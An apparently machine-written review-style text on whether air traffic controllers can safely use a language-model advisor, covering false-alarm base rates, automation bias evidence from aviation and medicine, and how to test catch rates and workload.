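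### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Signal detection theory sorts a warning tool's results into hits (alerts about real hazards), correct rejections (silence when there is no hazard), and two kinds of error, misses and false alarms.

The tool has to calculate a measure of danger, such as how close two aircraft will come, and give an alert when it crosses a threshold. If designers raise the threshold from five miles to seven, the tool will miss fewer conflicts but flag more pairs that would have passed safely.

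Suppose a tool checks 100,000 situations, of which 100 are real conflicts. If it detects 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless situations, it raises 95 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. Only about 1.9% of its 5,090 alerts are correct, even though it classifies 95% of all situations correctly.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba described this problem for cars in 1997, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate gives mostly false alarms. A stricter threshold raises the share of alerts that are real, but it also makes the tool miss more conflicts. If it cut detection to 80% and wrong flags to 1%, about 7.4% of the alerts would be real, and the tool would miss 20 in every 100 conflicts instead of five. To make half the alerts real while still detecting 95% of conflicts,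 the designers would have to cut the wrong flags from 5% to less than 0.1%.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, found the same pattern in the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In the better of two runs on recorded Chicago traffic, the probe detected 99% of conflicts and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other encounters, yet just 24.5% of its alerts were right. That share may be lower in normal traffic, because the testers had shifted flights in time to create enough conflicts. The published rates imply that about one encounter in 60 was a conflict. If conflicts were half as common, only about 14% of the alerts would be right.

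### Do working controllers ignore real alerts?

The "cry wolf" hypothesis holds that people who receive many false alerts start to ignore real ones or respond to them later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested it in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, using radar tracks from around 495 conflict alerts at American en route centers. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Their conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), explains that the researchers determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

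Contrary to the hypothesis, controllers at the centers with more false alerts did not miss more real ones or answer them later. More alerts went without a response at those centers, but the researchers found no evidence that these alerts were real, and not acting on a false alert is the right response. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithm needed no substantial change.

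This is good evidence against a *large* cry wolf effect at those false alarm rates, but the study could have missed a small one. The sample contained about 270 real alerts, so if false alarms made controllers ignore one real alert in 1,000, there would be only a 24% chance of seeing at least one such case. The study also can't show how controllers would treat a tool whose alerts are 98% false, since even at the worst center 42% of alerts were real.

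In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA team (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) analyzed 607 conflict alerts for which it had voice recordings. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route conflict alerts, and none of these cases involved an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The team estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts and urged the FAA to make reducing them a top priority.

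That estimate can be right even if only 45% of alerts are false, because a real alert can also be a nuisance. If a controller has already found a conflict and is about to solve it, the alert gives her no new information but still interrupts her.

The FAA had asked for the study after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. Accident investigators had also listed 11 cases since 2002 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. These cases show that controllers sometimes miss real alerts, which a sample of a few hundred could easily fail to reveal. They don't prove that false alarms were to blame, because a controller can also miss an alert that is too quiet or appears while she is looking elsewhere.

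*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that controllers may start to disregard a system's alerts in general if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The paper draws on 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace.

### Why students slowed down

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a controlled experiment with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms of different quality.

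| Alarm | Real failures it detected | False alarms | Average response time when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still responded to 93% of the real alarms, but they took longer than students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students with the aid were checking the gauge first. These students needed to check, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

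Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is trusting that silence means all is well. The misses reduced reliance, as expected, but the false alarms reduced both, although one would expect them to reduce only compliance. Even while the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, its users tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They didn't need to look, since the aid never missed a failure. Perhaps people who get many false alarms conclude that the whole system is bad.

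It is less certain that false alarms harm operators' other work than that they reduce compliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots also complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but their performance on a simulated flight control task improved.

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were false (32 of 72). That is almost exactly the rate at the American en route centers, so the share of false alarms can't explain why students slowed down and controllers apparently did not.

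A better explanation is that controllers often act before the alert, so it serves mainly as a backup. They also know their traffic, including which climbing aircraft will level off in time. The students' false alarms seem to have had no such explanation, and the students had only 20 practice trials to get used to them.

The measurements also differ. The false alarms slowed the students by 1.3 seconds. A slowdown that small would have been very hard to see in the controllers' radar tracks, because American en route radars of the time updated an aircraft's position only every 10 to 12 seconds.

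Controllers may not cope as well with a language model's recommendations, which take much longer to check than a conflict alert. If bad experiences led a controller to double-check every recommendation, as the students did with their gauge, the delay could be tens of seconds.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid starts to help people once it is right about 70% of the time. According to Rein and colleagues, the review covered 16 studies with 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly helped, –1 if it significantly hurt, and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or –2 for studies that tested several reliability levels. The best-fit line through these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

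Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with 12 studies, and measured how much each aid helped instead of just whether it did. Their line was

*d* = 7.11 × *R* – 4.64,

where *R* is the share of cases the aid got right and *d* is the gain in performance, in standard deviations. The gain is zero at *R* = 0.65, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. Just two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them there would be no break-even point to estimate.

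Only one of the 12 studies was about air traffic control. In that study, certified controllers gained almost nothing from an aid that was right 67% of the time (0.07 standard deviations) and a moderate amount from one that was right 75% of the time (0.49). Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers already do well without help, so even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might worsen their performance.

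A more basic problem with any such threshold is that the percentage depends on which cases the tester counts. In the Chicago run, the conflict probe was right in 94.8% of cases if the tester included every case where it correctly gave no alert, and in 24.4% if the tester excluded them all. Many of those cases involved aircraft 20 or more miles apart, which no controller would have worried about. A developer could raise the same tool's score from far below 70% to far above it by adding easy cases to the test.

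The right threshold also depends on how much harm errors do. Let *P* be the share of alerts that are correct, *B* the average benefit of a correct alert, and *H* the average harm of a false one. Alerts do more good than harm if *P* × *B* is greater than (1 – *P*) × *H*, which means that *P* must be greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit of a correct alert is 99 times the harm of a false one, more than 1% of alerts must be correct. This may be reasonable for a warning of a possible collision that a controller can dismiss at a glance.

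A wrong recommendation can do much more harm than a false alert that only makes a controller look. Suppose controllers followed every recommendation, and each wrong one caused a conflict as serious as the one a right one prevented. *B* and *C* would then be equal, and the advisor would do net good only if more than half its recommendations were right. The two tools therefore need different reliability thresholds.

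### What pilots do with collision avoidance advisories

Pilots must follow the collision avoidance system's resolution advisories, but radar data suggest that they often don't comply properly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 advisories in busy European airspace over 12 months. Eight seconds after the advisory, 38% of the aircraft had the required vertical speed by the industry's published criteria. A second method, which allows for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed, put the share at 55% and found that another 31% responded in the right direction but too weakly. For commands to climb or descend, compliance did not exceed 33% by either method.

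The industry criteria also classed 34% of responses as going in the opposite direction, compared with 1% under the second method, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because an aircraft can still be moving the wrong way after its pilot has responded correctly. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when the command to descend comes. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then maneuvers at a quarter of gravity, the standard assumption, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet a minute eight seconds after the command.

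Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why compliance was poor, so their results can't show a cry wolf effect. False alarms could plausibly contribute, since many advisories come from normal procedures with no risk of collision, and a pilot who can see the other aircraft may decide that a gentle response is enough. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of how many advisories pilots fail to follow ranged from 1% to 35%, which is wide enough to suggest that the sources were not all measuring the same thing.

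Compliance can matter as much as the quality of the advice. Suppose an advisory cuts the risk of a near collision to 5% of its original level when the pilot follows it, and has no effect otherwise. If 55% of pilots follow it, the remaining risk is 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 100%, or about 48% of the original. This estimate is too pessimistic because weak responses also help, but an applicant who simulates only perfect responses will overstate the benefit. Airbus has developed one function to reduce the number of advisories in congested airspace and another to help crews fly them correctly.

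### Guam: turning the warning off

False alarms can also lead an organization to switch a tool off. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit high ground on its approach to Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*.

Guam's radar facility had software called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low and is separate from the ground-proximity warning in the cockpit. After the crash, investigators found that the software could not give low-altitude alerts in almost all of Guam's airspace. According to the *GUAM ARTS-11A MSAW CHRONOLOGY* (1997), this was an intentional change to eliminate many nuisance alerts. Settings prepared in March 1993 restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring is far from the airport and makes up less than 4%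 of the area inside its outer edge.

The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poor handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by inhibiting the warning.

A high nuisance rate is a safety problem even if controllers respond perfectly to every alert they receive, because someone may eventually turn the tool off. A study of response times would have missed this danger, since there is no response to measure when the alert is off. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a suppression function that works like a snooze button, where the alert returns automatically when the situation meets further criteria. An authority could ask for the same function in an advisor, along with a record of who muted it and for how long.

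### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have tested alerts on far more cases than air traffic researchers have. Epic, an electronic health records supplier, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that independent researchers tested the first version at its standard thresholds and found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

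Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Even so, staff received many alerts, and most were wrong. AUC does not depend on how rare sepsis is, so a model with a good score can still produce many false alarms. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore calls for measuring detection and the share of correct alerts at thresholds that matter in practice.

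The share of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients flagged by the new version of the model had sepsis. But the model updates its estimate throughout a stay and can flag the same patient many times. When each prediction was counted separately, only about 4% of alerts were correct. The lower figure is the better guide to what nurses and doctors experience. An advisor that repeated or reworded its recommendation every few seconds would also need to be evaluated alert by alert.

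### What an applicant should measure

An applicant can get some of the necessary figures from shadow operation, before controllers see any of the advisor's output, but can get others only when controllers are responding to that output.

| Measure | Where to get it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are right | Shadow operation, counting each alert separately | A test set with more hazards than live traffic |
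| Nuisance alerts per hour for each controller | Shadow operation, with controllers reviewing the alerts afterward | Leaving out real alerts about conflicts the controller had already handled |
| Response time | Simulation with working controllers, then monitoring in service | An average that hides responses longer than the time budget |
| Real alerts that controllers ignored | Simulation with planted hazards, then monitoring in service | Too few real alerts, or participants who expect them |

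Suppose the tool from the base-rate example checks 200 situations an hour in one sector. It would give about ten false alerts an hour and one real alert every five hours. If each alert takes 45 seconds to check, the controller spends about seven and a half minutes of every hour on false alarms.

False alarms are hard to identify in shadow operation because controllers solve most conflicts before they happen. When the advisor gives an alert and the aircraft then pass safely, reviewers have to work out whether the alert was false or the controller had already dealt with the problem. The applicant should publish the rule for deciding this before anyone sees the results.

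Simulations tend to include too many real conflicts. Controllers who face six in an hour keep expecting the next one, so the exercise gives little evidence of how they would treat a real alert after five hours of false ones. At least some sessions should therefore use the false alarm rate from shadow operation and last long enough for controllers to get used to it. The real alert should come late and without warning.

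## Can an operator catch wrong advice in the time available?

False alarms make people doubt a tool, but people can also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a human, as Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said of SMART. This makes a fallible advisor safe only if the person notices the wrong recommendation, finds a better solution and carries it out in the time available.

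Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a controller clears an aircraft to climb because the advisor recommended it, although a third aircraft is flying 1,000 feet higher. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The advisor might handle one pair of aircraft correctly but miss a conflict between another pair 20 miles away, which the controller has stopped monitoring. Giving the controller the final decision doesn't prevent errors of omission, because she doesn't know that a decision is needed.

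### Controllers with an unreliable aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which controllers and pilots share responsibility for decisions. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

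One conflict is not enough to estimate a miss rate, but the comparison with unaided work suggests that the aid caused the harm, not the difficulty of the conflict. These were also professionals whose job is to find conflicts, so qualifications alone don't protect against errors of omission.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable support than without any, and that imperfect support made them significantly worse at detecting them. Misses seemed to hurt more than false alarms, but the difference was only marginal.

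In the same two researchers' 2010 experiment with certified controllers, an aid that was right 75% of the time helped more than one that was right 67% of the time. Data compiled by Rein and colleagues show that the 67% aid missed a third of the conflicts but gave no false alarms, while the 75% aid found every conflict but a quarter of its alerts were false. The result fits the idea that misses do more harm than false alarms, but the 75% aid's higher overall reliability could also explain it.

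Neither aid made controllers worse on average than having no aid, which is compatible with the 2005 result. Suppose unaided controllers find 90 of 100 conflicts. With an aid that flags 67 of the 100, they find all 67 and 23 of the other 33. The total is still 90, but their detection rate for the conflicts the aid missed has fallen from 90% to 70%. An authority that saw only the average would conclude that the aid was harmless.

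A second tool can help people notice that the first has failed. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. Some had a tool that highlighted conflicts and near misses but left them to find solutions, some had a tool that resolved conflicts automatically, and some had both. The automation failed only once for each person.

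When only the resolving tool failed, people who also had reliable highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the resolving tool alone, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. If the highlighting failed too, their miss rate was 15 points higher. It was 42 points higher among people who had only highlighting when it failed. Bowden and colleagues think people relied on the highlighting to know where to look. A conflict alert could therefore help controllers catch an advisor's mistakes, but only if the alert and the advisor don't fail in the same situations.

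*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also found that when the automation did less of the work, people were quicker to resolve conflicts it had missed.

### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers often disagree about how to solve a conflict, so an advisor could give safe advice that many of them dislike. The EU-funded MAHALO project tested whether personalizing advice or explaining it better would help. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the project's trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Weeks later they responded to advice that matched their own habits, matched the group's habits, or came from an optimizer that ignored both. The display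 showed the advised heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

In one of the two Swedish scenarios, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice, and in the other they agreed with personal advice more than with the optimizer's. But in one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimizer's advice. The personal models may have been poor, since each was based on only six attempts at a conflict and most controllers varied their solutions. Acceptance of the optimizer's advice depended partly on whether it kept the aircraft about as far apart as the controller preferred.

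The extra explanation had no significant overall effect, though controllers tended to accept less advice with it. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation made it easier for controllers to see where the advice differed from their own preferences. That would be good for safety, because an explanation should help people reject unsuitable advice as well as accept suitable advice.

In an earlier project, MUFASA, 16 controllers unknowingly received replays of their own solutions, and they accepted these more often and faster than other advice. But a language model trained on a controller's past clearances might learn that she usually turns the second aircraft left, and recommend this even when there is a thunderstorm to the left. The familiar style could make the error harder to spot. MAHALO can't show whether this happens, because all its models were meant to give workable advice.

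### Contradictory advice over Überlingen

Operators are even worse off when two trusted sources contradict each other, as the controller and the cockpit system did over Überlingen in 2002. The Zurich controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. He first told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. About seven seconds later, the cockpit system issued a command to climb. The controller then repeated his instruction and gave the wrong position for the Boeing. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the climb command, but the crew followed the controller.

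Nobody involved had enough information to settle the contradiction. The controller's screen did not show the cockpit commands, and the Tupolev's crew didn't know that the Boeing's crew had a command to descend. The rules were also unclear about which source pilots should follow.

In 2003, ICAO made explicit that the cockpit command takes priority. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

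The rule spares people a judgment they have no time to make. It is reasonable because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands and there is strong evidence that following them reduces collisions. A language model advisor would have neither advantage, so its advice should always have lower priority than a cockpit command. The software should also withdraw any recommendation for an aircraft whose pilot is responding to such a command. It can do this only if it is notified of the command in time, and at Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported theirs only in the last seconds.

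### Physicians who received wrong answers

The best evidence on wrong advice from language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

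The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of the first group's cases. If that group did as well as the other on the remaining cases, it lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

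In the trial, errors in the AI's advice went uncaught despite training, voluntary use and more than 12 minutes per case. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

People can also come to trust a system quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions did not come from an AI system, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice labelled as coming from AI.

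*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found that more training gave strong protection against wrong advice. That supports testing an advisor on newly licensed controllers as well as experienced ones.

Large trials in ordinary practice can look much more reassuring. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without help from a language model, and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the result favored the model but was not statistically significant. Reviewers of the adverse events found no sign of harm.

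This result is consistent with the Pakistani trial's. The Kenyan trial measured the overall effect of a model, including any errors it made, while the Pakistani trial measured the effect of wrong advice. An authority needs both results because a system can do little harm on average and still leave people very vulnerable to its rare errors.

### Do explanations and stated confidence help?

An explanation helps people reject wrong advice only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

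More important for safety, physicians kept their correct answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 decisions in which they had been right and the model was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer.

Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the physicians may have been less sure on the same questions where a misleading passage looked convincing. Even so, a citation about the right disease can make a wrong answer look verified. An air traffic advisor could likewise cite a real procedure that doesn't apply to the aircraft.

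Chanda and colleagues also point to earlier findings that heatmaps on medical images made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and that even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer.

Stated confidence could have the same weakness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are dangerous and controllers normally catch 80% of them, so four get through. The developer adds a "low confidence" label to 100 recommendations, 12 of them dangerous. Controllers check these more carefully and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, so 0.6 get through on average. But they check the other 900 less carefully and catch only 60% of the eight dangerous ones, so 3.2 get through. The total is 3.8, hardly better than the original four, even though the label identifies dangerous advice far better than chance.

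Feedback may work better. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answer after each piece of advice could adjust their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. A controller gets less of this feedback. If she rejects a recommended climb and turns the aircraft instead, she never finds out whether the climb would have worked. Replaying rejected and accepted recommendations in a simulator after a shift could supply some of the missing answers.

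### How far untimed tasks transfer to a control room

The medical percentages don't transfer directly to controllers. A controller sees the traffic develop and may already have a solution in mind when the advice arrives, which should help her reject a bad recommendation. But she also has other flights to watch, and waiting for more information can cause a loss of separation.

The difference in available time is also smaller than it appears. Chanda and colleagues estimated their session at 20 to 30 minutes, which is less than two minutes per question. But the physicians had no competing tasks, and they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which a controller could seldom do with an urgent conflict.

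*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with advice from an AI system that was not a language model. They abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure these switches were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the advice. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases reliance on automation, so nobody can assume a particular drop in how often operators catch wrong advice.

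The 7% figure does not imply that 93% of wrong advice was caught, because rates of this kind often count all decisions, including the many in which the advice was right. An authority needs the rate among only the decisions in which the error could happen. In the dermatology study, physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 cases where the model was wrong. Those cases were 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was initially right and the model was wrong.

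In their final estimates, the pathologists also gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Controllers might compromise in the same way. Suppose a controller would have turned an aircraft 30 degrees, but the advisor recommends 10 and she settles on 20. At 480 knots, the aircraft moves about 2.7 miles sideways in the next minute instead of 4. A log of accepted and rejected advice would record that she changed the recommendation, which might look as if she had caught the error.

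Emergency medicine comes closer to the pace of a control room. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a randomized pilot in which teams of students handled simulated trauma cases. Access to a language model did not make teams faster or more accurate, and in three of the 18 scenarios every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Teams with the model often paused to consult it or read its output, and their members talked to each other less. The participants were students, not licensed professionals, and poor prompts may explain some of the errors, but the pauses would matter in any job where decisions must be made within a minute.

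### Dividing up two minutes

A short-term conflict alert gives about 120 seconds of warning. The table shows how that time would be used if the recommendation were to climb 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. The human and radio times are illustrative, but the model's ten seconds is within the range researchers have measured.

| Step | Duration | Time since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces its recommendation | 10 seconds | 0–10 |
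| The controller notices and reads it | 10 seconds | 10–20 |
| She checks it | 40 seconds | 20–60 |
| She gives the instruction by radio | 6 seconds | 60–66 |
| The pilot reads it back | 6 seconds | 66–72 |
| The crew starts the climb | 8 seconds | 72–80 |
| The aircraft gains 1,000 feet | 40 seconds | 80–120 |

The operator has 50 seconds to act, and 40 are left for checking the advice after she reads it. That might be enough to confirm a good recommendation. But if the recommendation is bad, she also needs to find a replacement. If that takes 25 seconds, she has only 15 to discover that the advice is wrong.

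Small delays use up those 15 seconds quickly. If another pilot is talking on the frequency for ten seconds, she has five left. If the model takes 25 seconds instead of ten, she has none left and can reject the advice only by letting the aircraft get closer than the required separation.

Accepting advice is therefore quicker than rejecting it, which gives a controller under pressure a reason to accept wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra effort. An advisor could reduce that effort by showing two different solutions, although the controller would then have more to read and both could be wrong.

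### How many dangerous recommendations get through?

If a share *d* of recommendations is dangerous and operators catch a share *c* of those in time, the share that gets through is

*u* = *d* × (1 – *c*).

If 2% of recommendations are dangerous and the operator catches 80% of those, the share that become dangerous instructions is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or four in 1,000. An advisor that gives 500 recommendations a day would then lead to two dangerous instructions a day. Other layers of protection would prevent most of these from causing collisions, but an air traffic service could hardly accept that rate.

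| Share caught in time | Dangerous recommendations followed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 65% | 7 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 35% | 13 |

The 65% row matches the dermatologists' overall rate, and the 35% row matches their rate when a citation seemed to support the error. These rows show how much the result depends on *c*, but they are not predictions for controllers. If time pressure lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50%, the developer has to cut the dangerous share from 2% to 0.8% to keep the total at four.

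The two rates may also depend on each other. If only 0.5% of a better model's recommendations are dangerous, controllers may trust it more and catch just 40% of the dangerous ones. For every 1,000 recommendations, three dangerous ones would then get through, so a fourfold improvement in the model would reduce the danger by only a quarter.

Errors may also cluster in busy periods, when traffic is complicated and controllers have the least time to check. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, and four-fifths of those come in busy periods. If controllers catch 90% of the dangerous recommendations in quiet periods and 50% in busy ones, they catch 58% overall. They would then miss about eight in every 1,000 recommendations, compared with the two we would expect from a trial in light traffic.

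### Trials with inserted errors

An applicant who relies on the controller as a safeguard should have to measure *c* in a simulator, with licensed controllers from the kind of sector where the advisor will be used. The simulation should include the busiest traffic in which the applicant wants to use the advisor, along with radio calls, weather and the controllers' other usual tasks. The advisor should respond as slowly as it sometimes will in service.

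The wrong advice should come rarely, late and without warning, like the real alerts in a test of false alarms. A rate as high as the three flawed cases out of six in Pakistan makes a trial efficient but could make participants unusually suspicious. The best errors to insert are real ones from shadow operation, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The organizers can tell participants in advance that the advisor is fallible and roughly how often it errs, without saying when an error will come.

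Aviation researchers already run simulations with planned failures. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants handled more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once, spending eight minutes each with high, low and malfunctioning automation. A certification trial could use a similar workload, but its failures would need to be less frequent, because people soon become wary when automation malfunctions for a whole phase.

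Some sessions should leave a real conflict out of the advisor's output to test for errors of omission. Another group of controllers should handle the same traffic without an advisor, to help show whether the advisor caused a miss. The organizers should count an error as caught only if the controller issued a safe alternative in time. They should also record how often controllers reject good advice, because a controller who rejects all advice catches every error but gets no benefit from the advisor.

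Each controller's first inserted error is the most informative, since people will watch for another one afterward. A precise estimate therefore requires many controllers. If 50 controllers face one error each and 40 catch it, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If 2% of recommendations are dangerous, controllers could be missing between two and seven dangerous recommendations in every 1,000 they receive, and the safety case should assume the higher figure.

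## What does regular advice do to workload and skill?

Controllers in a simulator trial have spent years solving conflicts themselves, and the advisor is new to them. Daily use could change their workload, their awareness of the traffic and, after some months, their ability to work without the advisor. Workload and awareness can change within minutes, so a trial can measure them. Skill fades more slowly, and most of the evidence about it comes from pilots and doctors.

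### How researchers measure workload

Mental workload is roughly how much of a person's limited attention a job takes up. The most common way to measure it is to ask. In NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the 1980s, people rate six things from 0 to 100 after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of these and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is

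workload = Σ (*w* × *r*) / 15,

where *r* is the rating of an item and *w* is the number of times the person picked it.

Suppose an advisor lowers a controller's mental demand from 80 to 60 by proposing solutions, but raises her time pressure from 50 to 70 because she has to check them while they are still usable. If she picked mental demand five times and time pressure four times, her total score falls by only (5 × 20 – 4 × 20)/15, or 1.3 points, even though her job has changed a lot. An authority should therefore ask for the six ratings as well as the total.

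A questionnaire at the end of a session also averages out the busiest minutes. Some air traffic studies therefore prompt controllers to rate their workload every few minutes. Others add a secondary task, such as answering simple questions, and treat slower answers as a sign that the main job is taking more attention. Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity provide a continuous record without interrupting anyone, but they also react to stress, fatigue or lighting. Using several of these measures together is safer because each can mislead.

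Results from one control room may not hold in another. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) predicts that workload and vigilance will differ between en route, approach and tower controllers, and even between sectors.

### Why advice can add work

An advisor suggests solutions to the controller, but she needs time to check them. Suppose she handles ten conflicts an hour and needs 60 seconds to solve each one, for a total of 600 seconds. Checking a recommendation takes her 30 seconds, or 300 seconds for all ten conflicts. She rejects two of the recommendations and solves those conflicts herself, which takes another 120 seconds. The advisor also makes six recommendations about conflicts she has already planned for, and checking those takes 180 seconds. The total is again 600 seconds, so the advisor saves her no time.

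Experiments with other kinds of automation have produced mixed results too. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues found 12 experiments that compared people's reported workload under different amounts of automation. With more automation, workload fell in six, rose in two, and did not clearly change in four. Results for partly self-driving cars also vary. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving, and some found that drivers looked away from the road much more.

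### When there is too little to do

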